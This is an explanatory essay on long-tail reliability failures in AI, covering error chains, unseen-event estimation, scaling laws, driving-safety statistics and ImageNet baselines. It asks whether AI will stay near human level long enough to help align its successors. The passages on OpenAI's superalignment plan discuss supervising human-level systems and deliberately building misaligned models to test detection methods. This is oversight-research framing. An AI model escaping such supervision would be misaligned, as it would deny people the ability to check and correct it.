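# Long-Tail Reliability Failures and How Long AI Stays Near Human Performance

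## The question: does AI pause near human level before it becomes reliable?

A long-tail reliability failure is an error that an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes in an unusual situation. Each of these situations is rare, but there are many of them, and together they cause a large share of the system's failures. By the usual account, AI came close to typical human performance on tests of image recognition, speech recognition and driving years before anyone could depend on it for those tasks. Some people infer that AI will also spend years near human level in research. The inference matters because some proposals for controlling very powerful AI rely on help from roughly human-level systems.

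AI models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, but they "still can't reliably tell time," according to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by VentureBeat (2026). Paid work shows a similar gap. The Remote Labor Index gives real freelance projects to AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a score of 41.3% for that model in November 2026, alongside 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. A client who forwarded the model's projects without checking them would send out substandard work more than half the time. But the score is rising quickly. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and the Center for AI Safety's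 *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later recorded 15.8% for an earlier model, Fable 5.

### Average scores and rare failures

A benchmark, or standard test, usually measures the share of tasks a system gets right, which is its average-case performance. Two systems with the same average can differ greatly in worst-case performance, which is how badly a system does in the least favourable cases it will meet. Suppose two booking assistants each handle 95 out of 100 requests correctly. One fails on every group booking, so staff learn to take those calls themselves. The other fails on five requests that nobody can identify beforehand, and on one of them it refunds the wrong customer.

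Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, built a set of measures to expose such differences. The measures cover whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether its stated confidence predicts its failures, and how much harm those failures do. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose much faster than the combined reliability score. However, the measures were designed to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails the same task five times out of five gets a perfect score for consistency of outcome. A flat reliability score therefore does not mean that the agents failed as often in 2026 as in 2024.

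To judge whether AI pauses near human level, it is more useful to define reliability simply as how rarely a system fails across everything it meets in use, including unusual cases. Engineers count this in "nines". A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Over 1,000 tasks, those rates mean 100 failures, 10 failures and one failure. The last two rates are hard to distinguish with a 200-question test.

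How many nines of reliability a job needs depends on how closely people supervise the AI. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. Driving requires reliability near the top of the range. Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* roughly estimates that American drivers make one fatal mistake in ten billion decisions.

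The required success rate also changes how capable a system looks. Researchers often describe an agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 the horizon at 50% success would reach years or decades on software tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas. For 90% success on the same kind of task, it forecast a horizon more like hours or days.

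The long tail makes the later nines of reliability hard to reach. Suppose a driverless car mishandles 1,000 kinds of odd event, such as a sofa on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and meets each kind once in 100,000 miles. It then fails about once every 100 miles. Completely fixing one kind removes a thousandth of the failures. The next nine requires cutting failures tenfold, which takes 900 such fixes unless one fix happens to work for many kinds at once.

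Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it meets later. A car that learned to drive in Phoenix has hardly encountered ice, which is common in Minneapolis in January. For a customer-service agent, the shift can be as slight as a customer writing "end my plan" where earlier ones wrote "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues found, rather surprisingly, that most of their models handled broken tools and reformatted data well, but rewording the instructions still caused problems for many of them. A failure rate measured accurately in one setting can therefore be misleading in another.

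### Three meanings of "human level"

People who argue about how long AI will stay at human level often mean different things by "human level". Most commonly, they mean that a system's average score on a field's main test equals that of a human comparison group. Benchmark parity is the date when this first happens. The choice of group matters a lot, because typical human level means the performance of an ordinary competent adult, which is a far lower bar than that of a trained specialist in medicine or mathematics.

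A stricter meaning of "human level" is equal reliability, where the system fails no more often than people do in ordinary use, including all the unusual cases. A self-driving car can match human drivers on a set of test routes and still be much less reliable than they are in ordinary use.

The third is equal ability at every part of a job. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very capable AI, discussed it with Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Leike did not expect an AI doing research to have a person's mix of skills. Language models at the time were far better than people at translating and recalling facts, but worse at arithmetic. Filan said that AI is rarely exactly human-level at anything. Leike therefore defined his target as a share of tasks. The system would have to take over 99% or 99.9% of them to produce a great deal of research.

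The figure is so high because of Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job gets done 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* applies this to a paper that takes a person 100 hours to write and one hour to read and evaluate. If AI does the writing and a person does the checking, research speeds up a hundredfold.

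Reliability affects the speedup because it changes how long checking takes. If the AI's papers contain rare, well-hidden mistakes that take a careful reader 20 hours to find, the same arithmetic gives a speedup of five. A system could match researchers at every individual task and still contribute much less than its scores suggest.

### The argument for a long near-human period

The case for expecting years of roughly human-level AI research runs as follows.

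1. In several fields, AI reached typical human scores early.
2. It then took years to become reliable.
3. The cause of the delay was a long tail of rare errors.
4. Research has such a tail.
5. So AI will stay roughly human-level at research for years.

This argument generalizes from a handful of fields and could be wrong in several places. The delay may have had causes other than rare errors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects very rapid progress, argues that governments can keep driverless cars off the road well after the technology works. If that explains much of the delay, the history of driverless cars is weak evidence about an AI system that runs experiments inside its developer's own data centre, where no regulator has to approve each one.

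To conclude that a long tail of errors in research would cause years of delay, we must also assume that engineers will remove those errors about as slowly as they did elsewhere. The list leaves this assumption out. Engineers might be faster, since AI can now do some of the engineering. The meaning of "human level" also shifts, from a score on a test at the start of the list to the ability to do a researcher's job at the end. A model could be far above people at some parts of research and far below them at others for years, and whether that counts as "roughly human-level" depends partly on how the term is defined.

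### Why the length of the period matters

In July 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave itself four years to solve superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem. It first aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which it would then run on a vast scale.

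Developers trained models largely on human judgements of their answers, but people cannot reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are. They still have a chance with a human-level system, particularly if other AI systems help them evaluate its output. OpenAI therefore meant to train its automated researcher with that kind of help, search it automatically for bad behaviour and suspect internal workings, and test the whole procedure by deliberately building misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. Leike told Filan that the first such researchers would work out how to align a somewhat better version of themselves, which would do the same for the next, rather than starting with superintelligence.

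Every round of that process takes time, so the plan depends on how long systems remain useful enough to do the work and weak enough for people to supervise. One objection is that a system good enough for alignment research could soon help to build a much stronger successor. Leike replied that large training runs usually take a few months, and that the existing system would be available in the meantime. A few months with thousands of copies of a good researcher would be useful. Several years would be much more useful, because people could find mistakes in one generation before they relied on the next. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* raises the possibility of deliberately holding systems at human level and running many copies. A long tail of errors would impose a similar limit without anyone having to agree to it.

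A pause near human level would have drawbacks as well as benefits. The rare errors that kept an AI system near that level would also appear in its alignment research, where people may miss a subtle flaw in a safety method.

OpenAI is still pursuing a version of the automated AI researcher. Fortune (2026) reported in September 2026 that the company said it was making "strong progress" towards one by March 2028. Such a system could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Some people hope that using AI to help build AI will produce a breakthrough in alignment, but many safety experts fear this because it could also leave less time for anyone to check the results.

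### The opposing expectation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Vice that AI was unlikely to stop at "the human-ability station" and would probably "swoosh right by it." On this view, people should expect AI to pass quickly from slightly subhuman to radically superhuman, however long it takes to get near human level. One argument for this view is that human brains are so alike that the whole range of human ability must be narrow. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) challenges that argument, and *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) cites the historical record of slow progress against it.

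Yudkowsky's case relies more on how AI could affect its own development. Once AI is better than people at designing AI, past rates of progress are no longer a guide, because people set those rates. Even steady progress might look abrupt from outside. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200, which also takes one year, carries it through the entire ordinary human range and transforms society.

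Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took the other side, answered that AI mediocre at improving itself will come before AI great at it, so the change should be visible well in advance. He still gave a fast transition about one chance in three. In a gradual transition, developers can test systems slightly below human level and learn from what goes wrong, but in a sudden one they need to have safety methods ready beforehand, without that trial and error.

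AI could move past human level quickly even if its reliability improves slowly and a long tail of errors persists. Systems that make frequent mistakes could still speed up the design of better ones, provided that discarding the failed attempts takes few resources.

### What counts as a stall

Stalls can be measured in past cases if a stall is defined as the period from when a system matches humans on the main benchmark to when it is at least as reliable as typical humans in ordinary use. Progress can continue during a stall. Suppose a system matches humans on the benchmark in 2030 but fails once in 100 cases in ordinary use, where people fail once in 10,000. It needs two more nines of reliability, meaning two tenfold cuts in its failure rate. If each cut takes three years, the stall lasts until 2036, even though the failure rate falls throughout.

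The start and end of a stall can both be hard to date. An easy benchmark or a weak comparison group makes the stall seem to start earlier and last longer. The end is harder to observe because it takes a great deal of use to show that a system fails as rarely as people do. In fields where AI has not yet reached that point, we can know only the stall's minimum length. OpenAI's plan also needs a slightly different interval, from the first system able to do useful alignment research to the first that people can no longer supervise. That interval could end before the system is as reliable as a human researcher.

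Each premise needs its own test. Benchmark scores and deployment records help show whether AI reached typical human scores early and how long it then took to become reliable. To find out whether rare errors caused the delay, researchers have to change the images or recordings while keeping the task the same, and see what errors appear. For research, the evidence comes from how AI agents perform on research tasks and what happens when laboratories give them real work. The forecast that AI will stay near human level for years also depends on whether mistakes in research are as serious and as hard to catch as mistakes in driving.

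## Why rare failures take so long to remove

Fairly simple probability explains much of why rare errors do so much damage and why developers are slow to remove them. The formulas that predict long delays also allow sudden jumps, so the argument is less one-sided than people tend to assume.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose an AI agent works through a job of *n* steps, gets each step right with probability *p*, and fails the job if it gets any step wrong. If mistakes are independent across steps, it finishes the job with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes 37% of 100-step jobs. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of them.

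An agent that completes each step with probability *p* finishes a job of *n* steps half the time when *p*ⁿ = 0.5, or *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. That length is 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 at 99.9%, so one more nine makes it ten times greater. The gain can look abrupt to someone who tests only long jobs. On 500-step jobs, the agent succeeds 0.7% of the time at 99% per step, 61% at 99.9%, and 95% at 99.99%.

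Short tests can make progress seem to slow while the length of job a model can complete grows exponentially, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of job a model can complete half the time, to 138 steps. Raising it to 99.75% doubles the length again, although the gain in accuracy is only half as large. Sinha and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months for the length of software tasks that agents complete half the time. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the task, adding one more nine to the accuracy per step, which means cutting the error rate tenfold, takes 3.3 doublings, or just under two years.

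To test whether real models behave like the formula, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. A language model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would complete 69 turns without an error half the time, but the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15 turns.

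Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and the models' accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Very large models did well with long records but still did badly when the records were full of errors. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In this case, at least, a different kind of training removed a whole class of failures at once, whereas people usually picture long-tail failures being removed one by one.

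In another test, each model had to add up many words in a single turn, and the researchers measured the largest number of steps it could handle with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply one mistake in about 10,000 steps and Gemini's one in about 540. GPT-5 and Gemini were both leading models of the same year, yet their reliability differed by more than one nine.

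Real jobs offer many more ways to go wrong than this task does, but they often let an agent go back and correct a mistake, which the task's scoring gave no credit for. An agent that notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes in effect adds a nine to its reliability, going from 99% to 99.9%, for example, without making fewer mistakes. Retries and votes among several copies can also help, though voting made little difference in these experiments.

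A constant error rate also fits poorly with some forecasts. It implies that the tasks an agent completes 50% of the time are only 6.6 times as long as those it completes 90% of the time. Redwood Research's forecast for the end of 2026 had a far larger gap. If the forecast is right, some tasks are much harder for agents than others of the same length, and researchers who fit hazard-rate models to agents' results have to account for this.

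### Situations that nobody has recorded

The chain formula takes the accuracy per step as given. A long tail makes that accuracy hard to raise, because developers cannot train or test a system on a situation they have neither met nor imagined. They can, however, estimate how much they are missing.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws *n* balls, putting each one back, and wants to know how likely the next ball is to have a new colour. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of colours seen exactly once divided by *n*. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) states the same estimate for species rather than colours. To see why it works, suppose we set aside one draw and check whether its colour appears among the others. The colour is missing only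 if it was drawn exactly once, so the share of such draws estimates how often a draw brings a new colour.

The driverless car in the earlier example can meet 1,000 kinds of odd event, each about once in 100,000 miles. After 100,000 miles it has met about 1,000 odd events. By chance, about 368 kinds have occurred once, 264 more than once, and 368 not at all. Dividing the 368 kinds seen once by the 1,000 events gives an estimated 37% chance that the next odd event will be new. This is correct, because 368 of the 1,000 equally common kinds have not yet occurred.

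The same reasoning applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears many times in a language model's training data, but an ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a minimum rate of false answers from the share of questions that appear only once in the data.

Forecasting further ahead is harder. A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds will turn up in additional draws. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials*, it performs well until the additional draws equal the original sample and can become unstable after that. A company with records of 10 million miles can estimate fairly well how many new kinds of failure will appear in the next 10 million miles, but not in the next billion.

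How long the surprises last depends on how their frequencies vary. If all 1,000 kinds are about equally rare and the car's developer fixes each one after meeting it once, 230,000 miles of driving are enough to remove 90% of them. Another 230,000 miles remove 90% of the rest. A fleet of 100 cars could drive both distances in a few weeks, so 1,000 problems of this sort need not cause a long delay.

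Suppose some kinds of event happen every thousand miles and others every billion. The developer quickly fixes the common ones, and those that remain take longer and longer to show up. If the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on, the share of events whose kind has not yet been seen eventually falls in proportion to one over the square root of the miles driven. Each tenfold cut in that share then takes 100 times as many miles. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare events make up this much of the total.

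Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that driving has a heavy tail, and compares it to learning about a lottery from a million tickets. The grand prize is the main reason people play, but the odds of winning it are one in 292 million, so the sample would probably not include a winning ticket. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile and similarly important.

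Some of Koopman's examples are unusual only in how they combine people, poles and stop signs, all of which appear in any decent set of training data. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then continue. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

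The number of possible failures grows quickly when subsystems interact. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a failure, and counts a trillion places where problems can occur. That figure counts each group of six many times, in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups, still far too many to fix one at a time. One commenter replied that failures can be numerous without being likely, and that actual cars failed in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Another pointed out that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate drops below some threshold, and that ordinary testing and fixing may be enough to get there.

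Both replies seem right to me only to the extent that the rarest failures carry little of the total risk, which we have to measure rather than deduce. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that a shifted power law, which is a heavy-tailed distribution, describes the variation in how both people and automated systems drive. Models that represent this tail badly often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates. The finding supports Koopman's view, but it concerns how vehicles behave, and the surprises they meet could be distributed differently.

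In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. The later article is instead about whether companies can catch enough rare events to make the remaining risk tolerable. Its guess is that this is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. One reason is that retraining on a known problem does not always fix it. The guess is based on experience of the industry, because the mathematics alone is compatible with anything from weeks to centuries.

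### What one more nine costs

Developers can also measure how errors fall as training data grows. Error often follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to the amount of data raised to a negative exponent, −*b*. A tenfold cut in error then requires 10^(1/*b*) times as much data, which is 10 times as much if the exponent is −1 and 100 times as much if it is −0.5.

Theory often predicts one of those two exponents, but Hestness, Narang and colleagues usually measured much flatter curves in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models on larger and larger portions of datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time. Most of the exponents fell between −0.07 and −0.35.

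If the amount of data grows exponentially, each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time. Suppose data grows tenfold every two years. At an exponent of −0.5, each nine needs two tenfold increases, which take four years. In general, at an exponent of −*b*, the time per nine is the time data takes to grow tenfold, divided by *b*.

| Exponent | Data needed for one more nine | Time per nine if data grows tenfold every two years |
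|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 times as much | 2 years |
| −0.5 | 100 times as much | 4 years |
| −0.35 | about 720 times as much | 5.7 years |
| −0.07 | about 190 trillion times as much | 29 years |

The last row is better read as a warning about flat curves than as a forecast. Some of the measured curves track an average penalty for poor predictions, which may not fall at the same rate as the number of failures. The curves also show the effect of adding more data of the same kind, but a developer who knows that a car struggles with roadworks can record driving through roadworks, which should help far more than the same number of random miles.

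Better model designs can also reduce error. Hestness and colleagues found that improved models lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. Each improvement therefore cuts error once, but repeated improvements can add up. If new designs halve the error every year, reliability gains a nine every 3.3 years with no additional data. Measured error can also have a floor. If one case in 100 is so ambiguous or badly labelled that no model could get it right, more data cannot raise the measured score above 99%.

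Andrej Karpathy arrived at a similar rule from about five years of working on self-driving at Tesla. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described progress as a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work. Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in those five years, or roughly one every two years.

If "work" means collecting data, the rule conflicts with the power laws, because each nine should need many times more data than the one before. A constant time per nine fits the power laws well if the data grew fast enough. Gaining two nines in five years would have required 100 times as much data at an exponent of −1, which is plausible for a company whose fleet is growing. At −0.5 it would have required 10,000 times as much, which is less plausible, and better designs or a deliberate search for difficult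 examples would probably have had to contribute. Karpathy was recalling from memory and did not say which failures counted, so the exponent cannot be determined from his numbers.

Reliability also improves more slowly if the fleet stops growing. If failure rate scales with data at an exponent of −0.5, a fleet of fixed size that has collected data for one year needs 99 more years to cut its failure rate tenfold from data alone.

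Patel objected that much of the delay in self-driving came from developing basic perception and common sense, which current models already have. Deploying them in a new field might be like launching an existing self-driving car in another city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was not convinced that models already have so much of what they need, since they still make mistakes and have many gaps. They agreed that software is easier to deploy than anything physical. Karpathy added that the slow work of removing rare failures matters mainly where failures do serious harm, as in driving and software that holds personal data, and much less in casual programming.

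### Proving that failures are rare

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars must travel to demonstrate that their failures are rare.

Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is the chain formula again. A clean record is persuasive only if a car as dangerous as a human driver would rarely achieve one. For 95% confidence, such a car should have only a 5% chance of doing so, which gives:

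(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*)

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *F*, the death rate per mile, is 0.0000000109. For a number this small, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, and ln 0.05 is about −3. Dividing 3 by *F* gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

For any rare failure, dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials without a failure needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher. To show that an AI researcher makes a serious mistake in no more than one project in 1,000, people would have to check about 3,000 projects and find no serious mistakes. A flawless 30-mile ride in a self-driving car shows only that the car fails less than about once in 10 miles. Karpathy had what seemed a perfect ride in an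 early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close.

A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of passing this test, because it would cause an average of three deaths in 275 million miles. To have an 80% chance of driving that far without a death, the car must be about 13 times safer than human drivers, which is more than one extra nine of reliability. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

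More precise comparisons take much longer. If a car's death rate is close to the human rate, estimating it to within 20% takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would need 400 years to drive. Showing that a car is 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles. Injury rates are easier to compare because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches the human rate.

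A larger fleet covers the necessary miles sooner. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, noted that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 275 million miles in just over five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. But Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, pointed out that every software update and every change on the roads may invalidate the earlier miles as evidence of safety.

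Another engineer in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thought it unrealistic to judge a car by its mileage alone, as if nothing were known about how it was developed. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and its miles should add to the confidence those precautions justify. Counting the precautions can reduce the distance needed to show that the car is safe, but it requires an argument about how much confidence they justify.

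The recorded end of a past stall can come well after the real end, because some of the delay is time spent collecting proof.

### How reliable are people?

Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* estimates that people make one fatal mistake in 10 billion driving decisions, by multiplying 100 million miles per death by an assumed 100 decisions per mile. That is ten nines of reliability, though the post mistakenly prints eleven (99.999999999%). Vance compares this with about 99.997% for text models that Redwood Research had trained to be unusually reliable, and concludes that people were around 100,000 times better.

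Similar reliability estimates for other jobs are lower but still demanding. Cosmetic surgery kills about one in 300,000 healthy patients. If each operation has 200 chances for a fatal mistake, surgeons make one in about 60 million chances. All these figures depend on the assumed number of decisions. With one decision per mile instead of 100, drivers would have eight nines.

Several commenters objected that few of those decisions are matters of life and death. A driver who drifts out of a lane usually notices and steers back. Suppose drivers make a mistake once in 1,000 decisions, or once every 10 miles. They would make 10 million mistakes in 100 million miles, but Kalra and Paddock's figures give only 190 reported crashes and about one death over that distance. On these assumptions, the driver's own decisions have three nines of reliability. The other seven come from drivers noticing mistakes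 in time, other people getting out of the way, and crashes that kill no one.

Engineers deserve some of the credit too, because they design roads and cars around the mistakes people make. One commenter recalled tests in which drivers steered more precisely with joysticks than with wheels but crashed more often, because it was easier to make an extreme movement by accident. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the decline to better vehicle design, so drivers did not necessarily become more careful.

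So an AI system may not need ten nines of reliability at every decision to be as safe as a person, but it or its surroundings must be able to correct or tolerate its mistakes. An AI driver that makes mistakes as rarely as people do could still crash more often if its mistakes are stranger, because guard rails and other drivers' habits developed to cope with human mistakes. Another commenter argued that it hardly matters whether people's reliability is innate or comes from their training and tools if AI cannot use the same support.

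The national death rate is also an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the data Kalra and Paddock used. An ordinary sober driver is safer than this average, so matching a typical human driver is a stricter standard than matching the national death rate. But the average is the right comparison for deciding whether robots should replace all drivers, because they would also replace the drunk and exhausted ones.

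People also avoid errors by being cautious before they have identified a danger. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin to see from the car.

An AI system can abstain in the same way. Suppose it fails on 10 cases in 10,000, but can pick out 100 doubtful cases that include nine of those failures. If it hands those 100 to a competent person, reliability gains a nine, rising from 99.9% to 99.99%, and the system still handles 99% of the cases. One of Vance's commenters thought existing systems for reading handwritten digits could reach six or seven nines by answering "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2%. Vance doubted that this would carry over to complicated tasks without a lot of engineering for each one.

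Robotaxi companies already depend on abstention, with remote assistants who advise a car when its confidence is low. Koopman considers this sensible but sees a serious weakness, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations and may not request help. When a car does request help, the assistant can need tens of seconds to understand the situation while traffic keeps moving around the car.

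## Controlled tests of image recognition

The usual date for AI reaching human level at image recognition is 2015, based on a contest that used ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, research groups competed each year on a part of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million images. A program could make five guesses about each test photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the label.

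### Where the human score came from

The widely quoted human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person. For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) built a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. The annotator who scored 5.1% practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. A second annotator practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, often because the right category, though listed, didn't come to mind. GoogLeNet, the program that won the 2014 contest, got 6.8% wrong on the first annotator's 1,500 test photographs.

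People with no practice do much worse. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports accuracies from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%, for five people who had no time limit. The five were the researchers and a few of their friends, so the figure is rough, but it is the closest available estimate of typical human performance on this test.

Much of the difficulty comes from the categories, more than 120 of which are kinds of dog. Most adults can recognise a dog but can't tell whether it is a Kelpie, while a program learns from an average of over a thousand labelled photographs per category. Of the first annotator's 76 errors, 28 came from confusing similar animals or missing other fine distinctions, and 18 came from overlooking a category. Only 7 of GoogLeNet's 102 errors involved fine distinctions. Another 22 came from small or thin objects, such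 as an ant on a stem, 13 from colour filters on photographs, and 6 from drawings, toys and other abstract versions of an object. The annotator made no errors for these last three reasons.

Programs passed the untrained median in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet reached an error of 15.3%, or 16.4% without extra training data. In February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the first published result below 5.1%. They cautioned that this did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. Their program still missed about half the letter openers. Later that year, a single ResNet, another Microsoft design, reached 4.49% on the validation images, and the team's contest entry reached 3.57%. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error was 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired this part of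 the contest.

The annotator labeled only 1,500 photographs, so their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%. The February result was therefore a tie, while ResNet's contest entry, at 3.57%, was a clear win. If the annotator had known the animals well enough to make only as many fine-grained errors as GoogLeNet, their error rate would have been about 3.7%, which ResNet still just beat. If they had also never overlooked a category, it would have been about 2.5%, and programs would have passed it by 2017. The unfair categories therefore shift the 2015 date by two years at most.

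### Distorted pictures

The contest drew its test photographs from the same source as its training photographs, so a high score was little evidence of how well a program would do on other kinds of pictures. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) tested people and programs on photographs distorted in 12 ways, including blur, rotation, low contrast and random noise. To remove the programs' advantage with dog breeds, they cut the choice to 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern that kept them from studying it longer, and then clicked on a category.

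Over 82,880 trials, people recognised images about as well as three well-known networks when only the colours changed, slightly better at low contrast, and much better with noise, blur or rotation. The networks included GoogLeNet and a version of ResNet, the design that had beaten the human score in 2015. Under heavy noise, that ResNet classified almost every image as a bottle.

The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. Each network was far more accurate than people on the distortion it was trained on, but the training hardly helped with other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, and the two look much alike to a person. Networks trained on eight kinds of picture, including one of these two noises, scored 11% to 14% on the other. Random guessing scores 6%, and a network trained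 on the tested noise scores over 70%.

This is the most direct evidence in any field that unfamiliar cases, rather than some outside obstacle, kept AI below human reliability, because the objects and the question stayed the same and only the kind of picture changed. It also supports the pessimistic view of the long tail, in which fixing one kind of failure does not fix the next. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that nobody can train a network on every possible distortion.

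In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) ran 17 controlled image-recognition tests on 90 people and 52 models. The best models beat people on 12 of the tests. People stayed ahead on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

The amount of training data made the biggest difference. The strongest model, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million images and averaged 83% across the tests, against 56% for a standard ResNet trained on about a million. The large increase in data improved results on many kinds of distortion together, without developers having to work through them one by one. Fixes like this make a long tail of failures much less work to correct than the number of failure types suggests.

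The 2021 result falls short of full parity for two reasons. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and might have done better with more time. Large collections of web images also contain many greyscale and low-contrast pictures, so some of the distortions were probably no longer new to the models.

Models and people also often failed on different pictures. The researchers scored the overlap in their errors from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, where two observers get exactly the same pictures wrong. Noisy Student scored 0.17 with people, and CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 0.28. A model that makes as many errors as people could therefore still cause more trouble in use, as with strange mistakes in driving.

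### New photographs of ordinary things

Blur and noise are artificial, so other researchers collected new photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. The models that did best on the old set also did best on the new one, which suggests that years of competition had produced real progress and the new photographs were a little harder.

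ObjectNet, also from 2019, made a bigger change by paying people to photograph household objects from odd angles and in unusual places. Models' accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. ImageNet-A went further, using 7,500 natural photographs chosen because a standard network got them wrong. A different network scored about 2%. That score is low partly because any system does poorly on images selected for fooling similar systems, but it does show that very different networks share blind spots.

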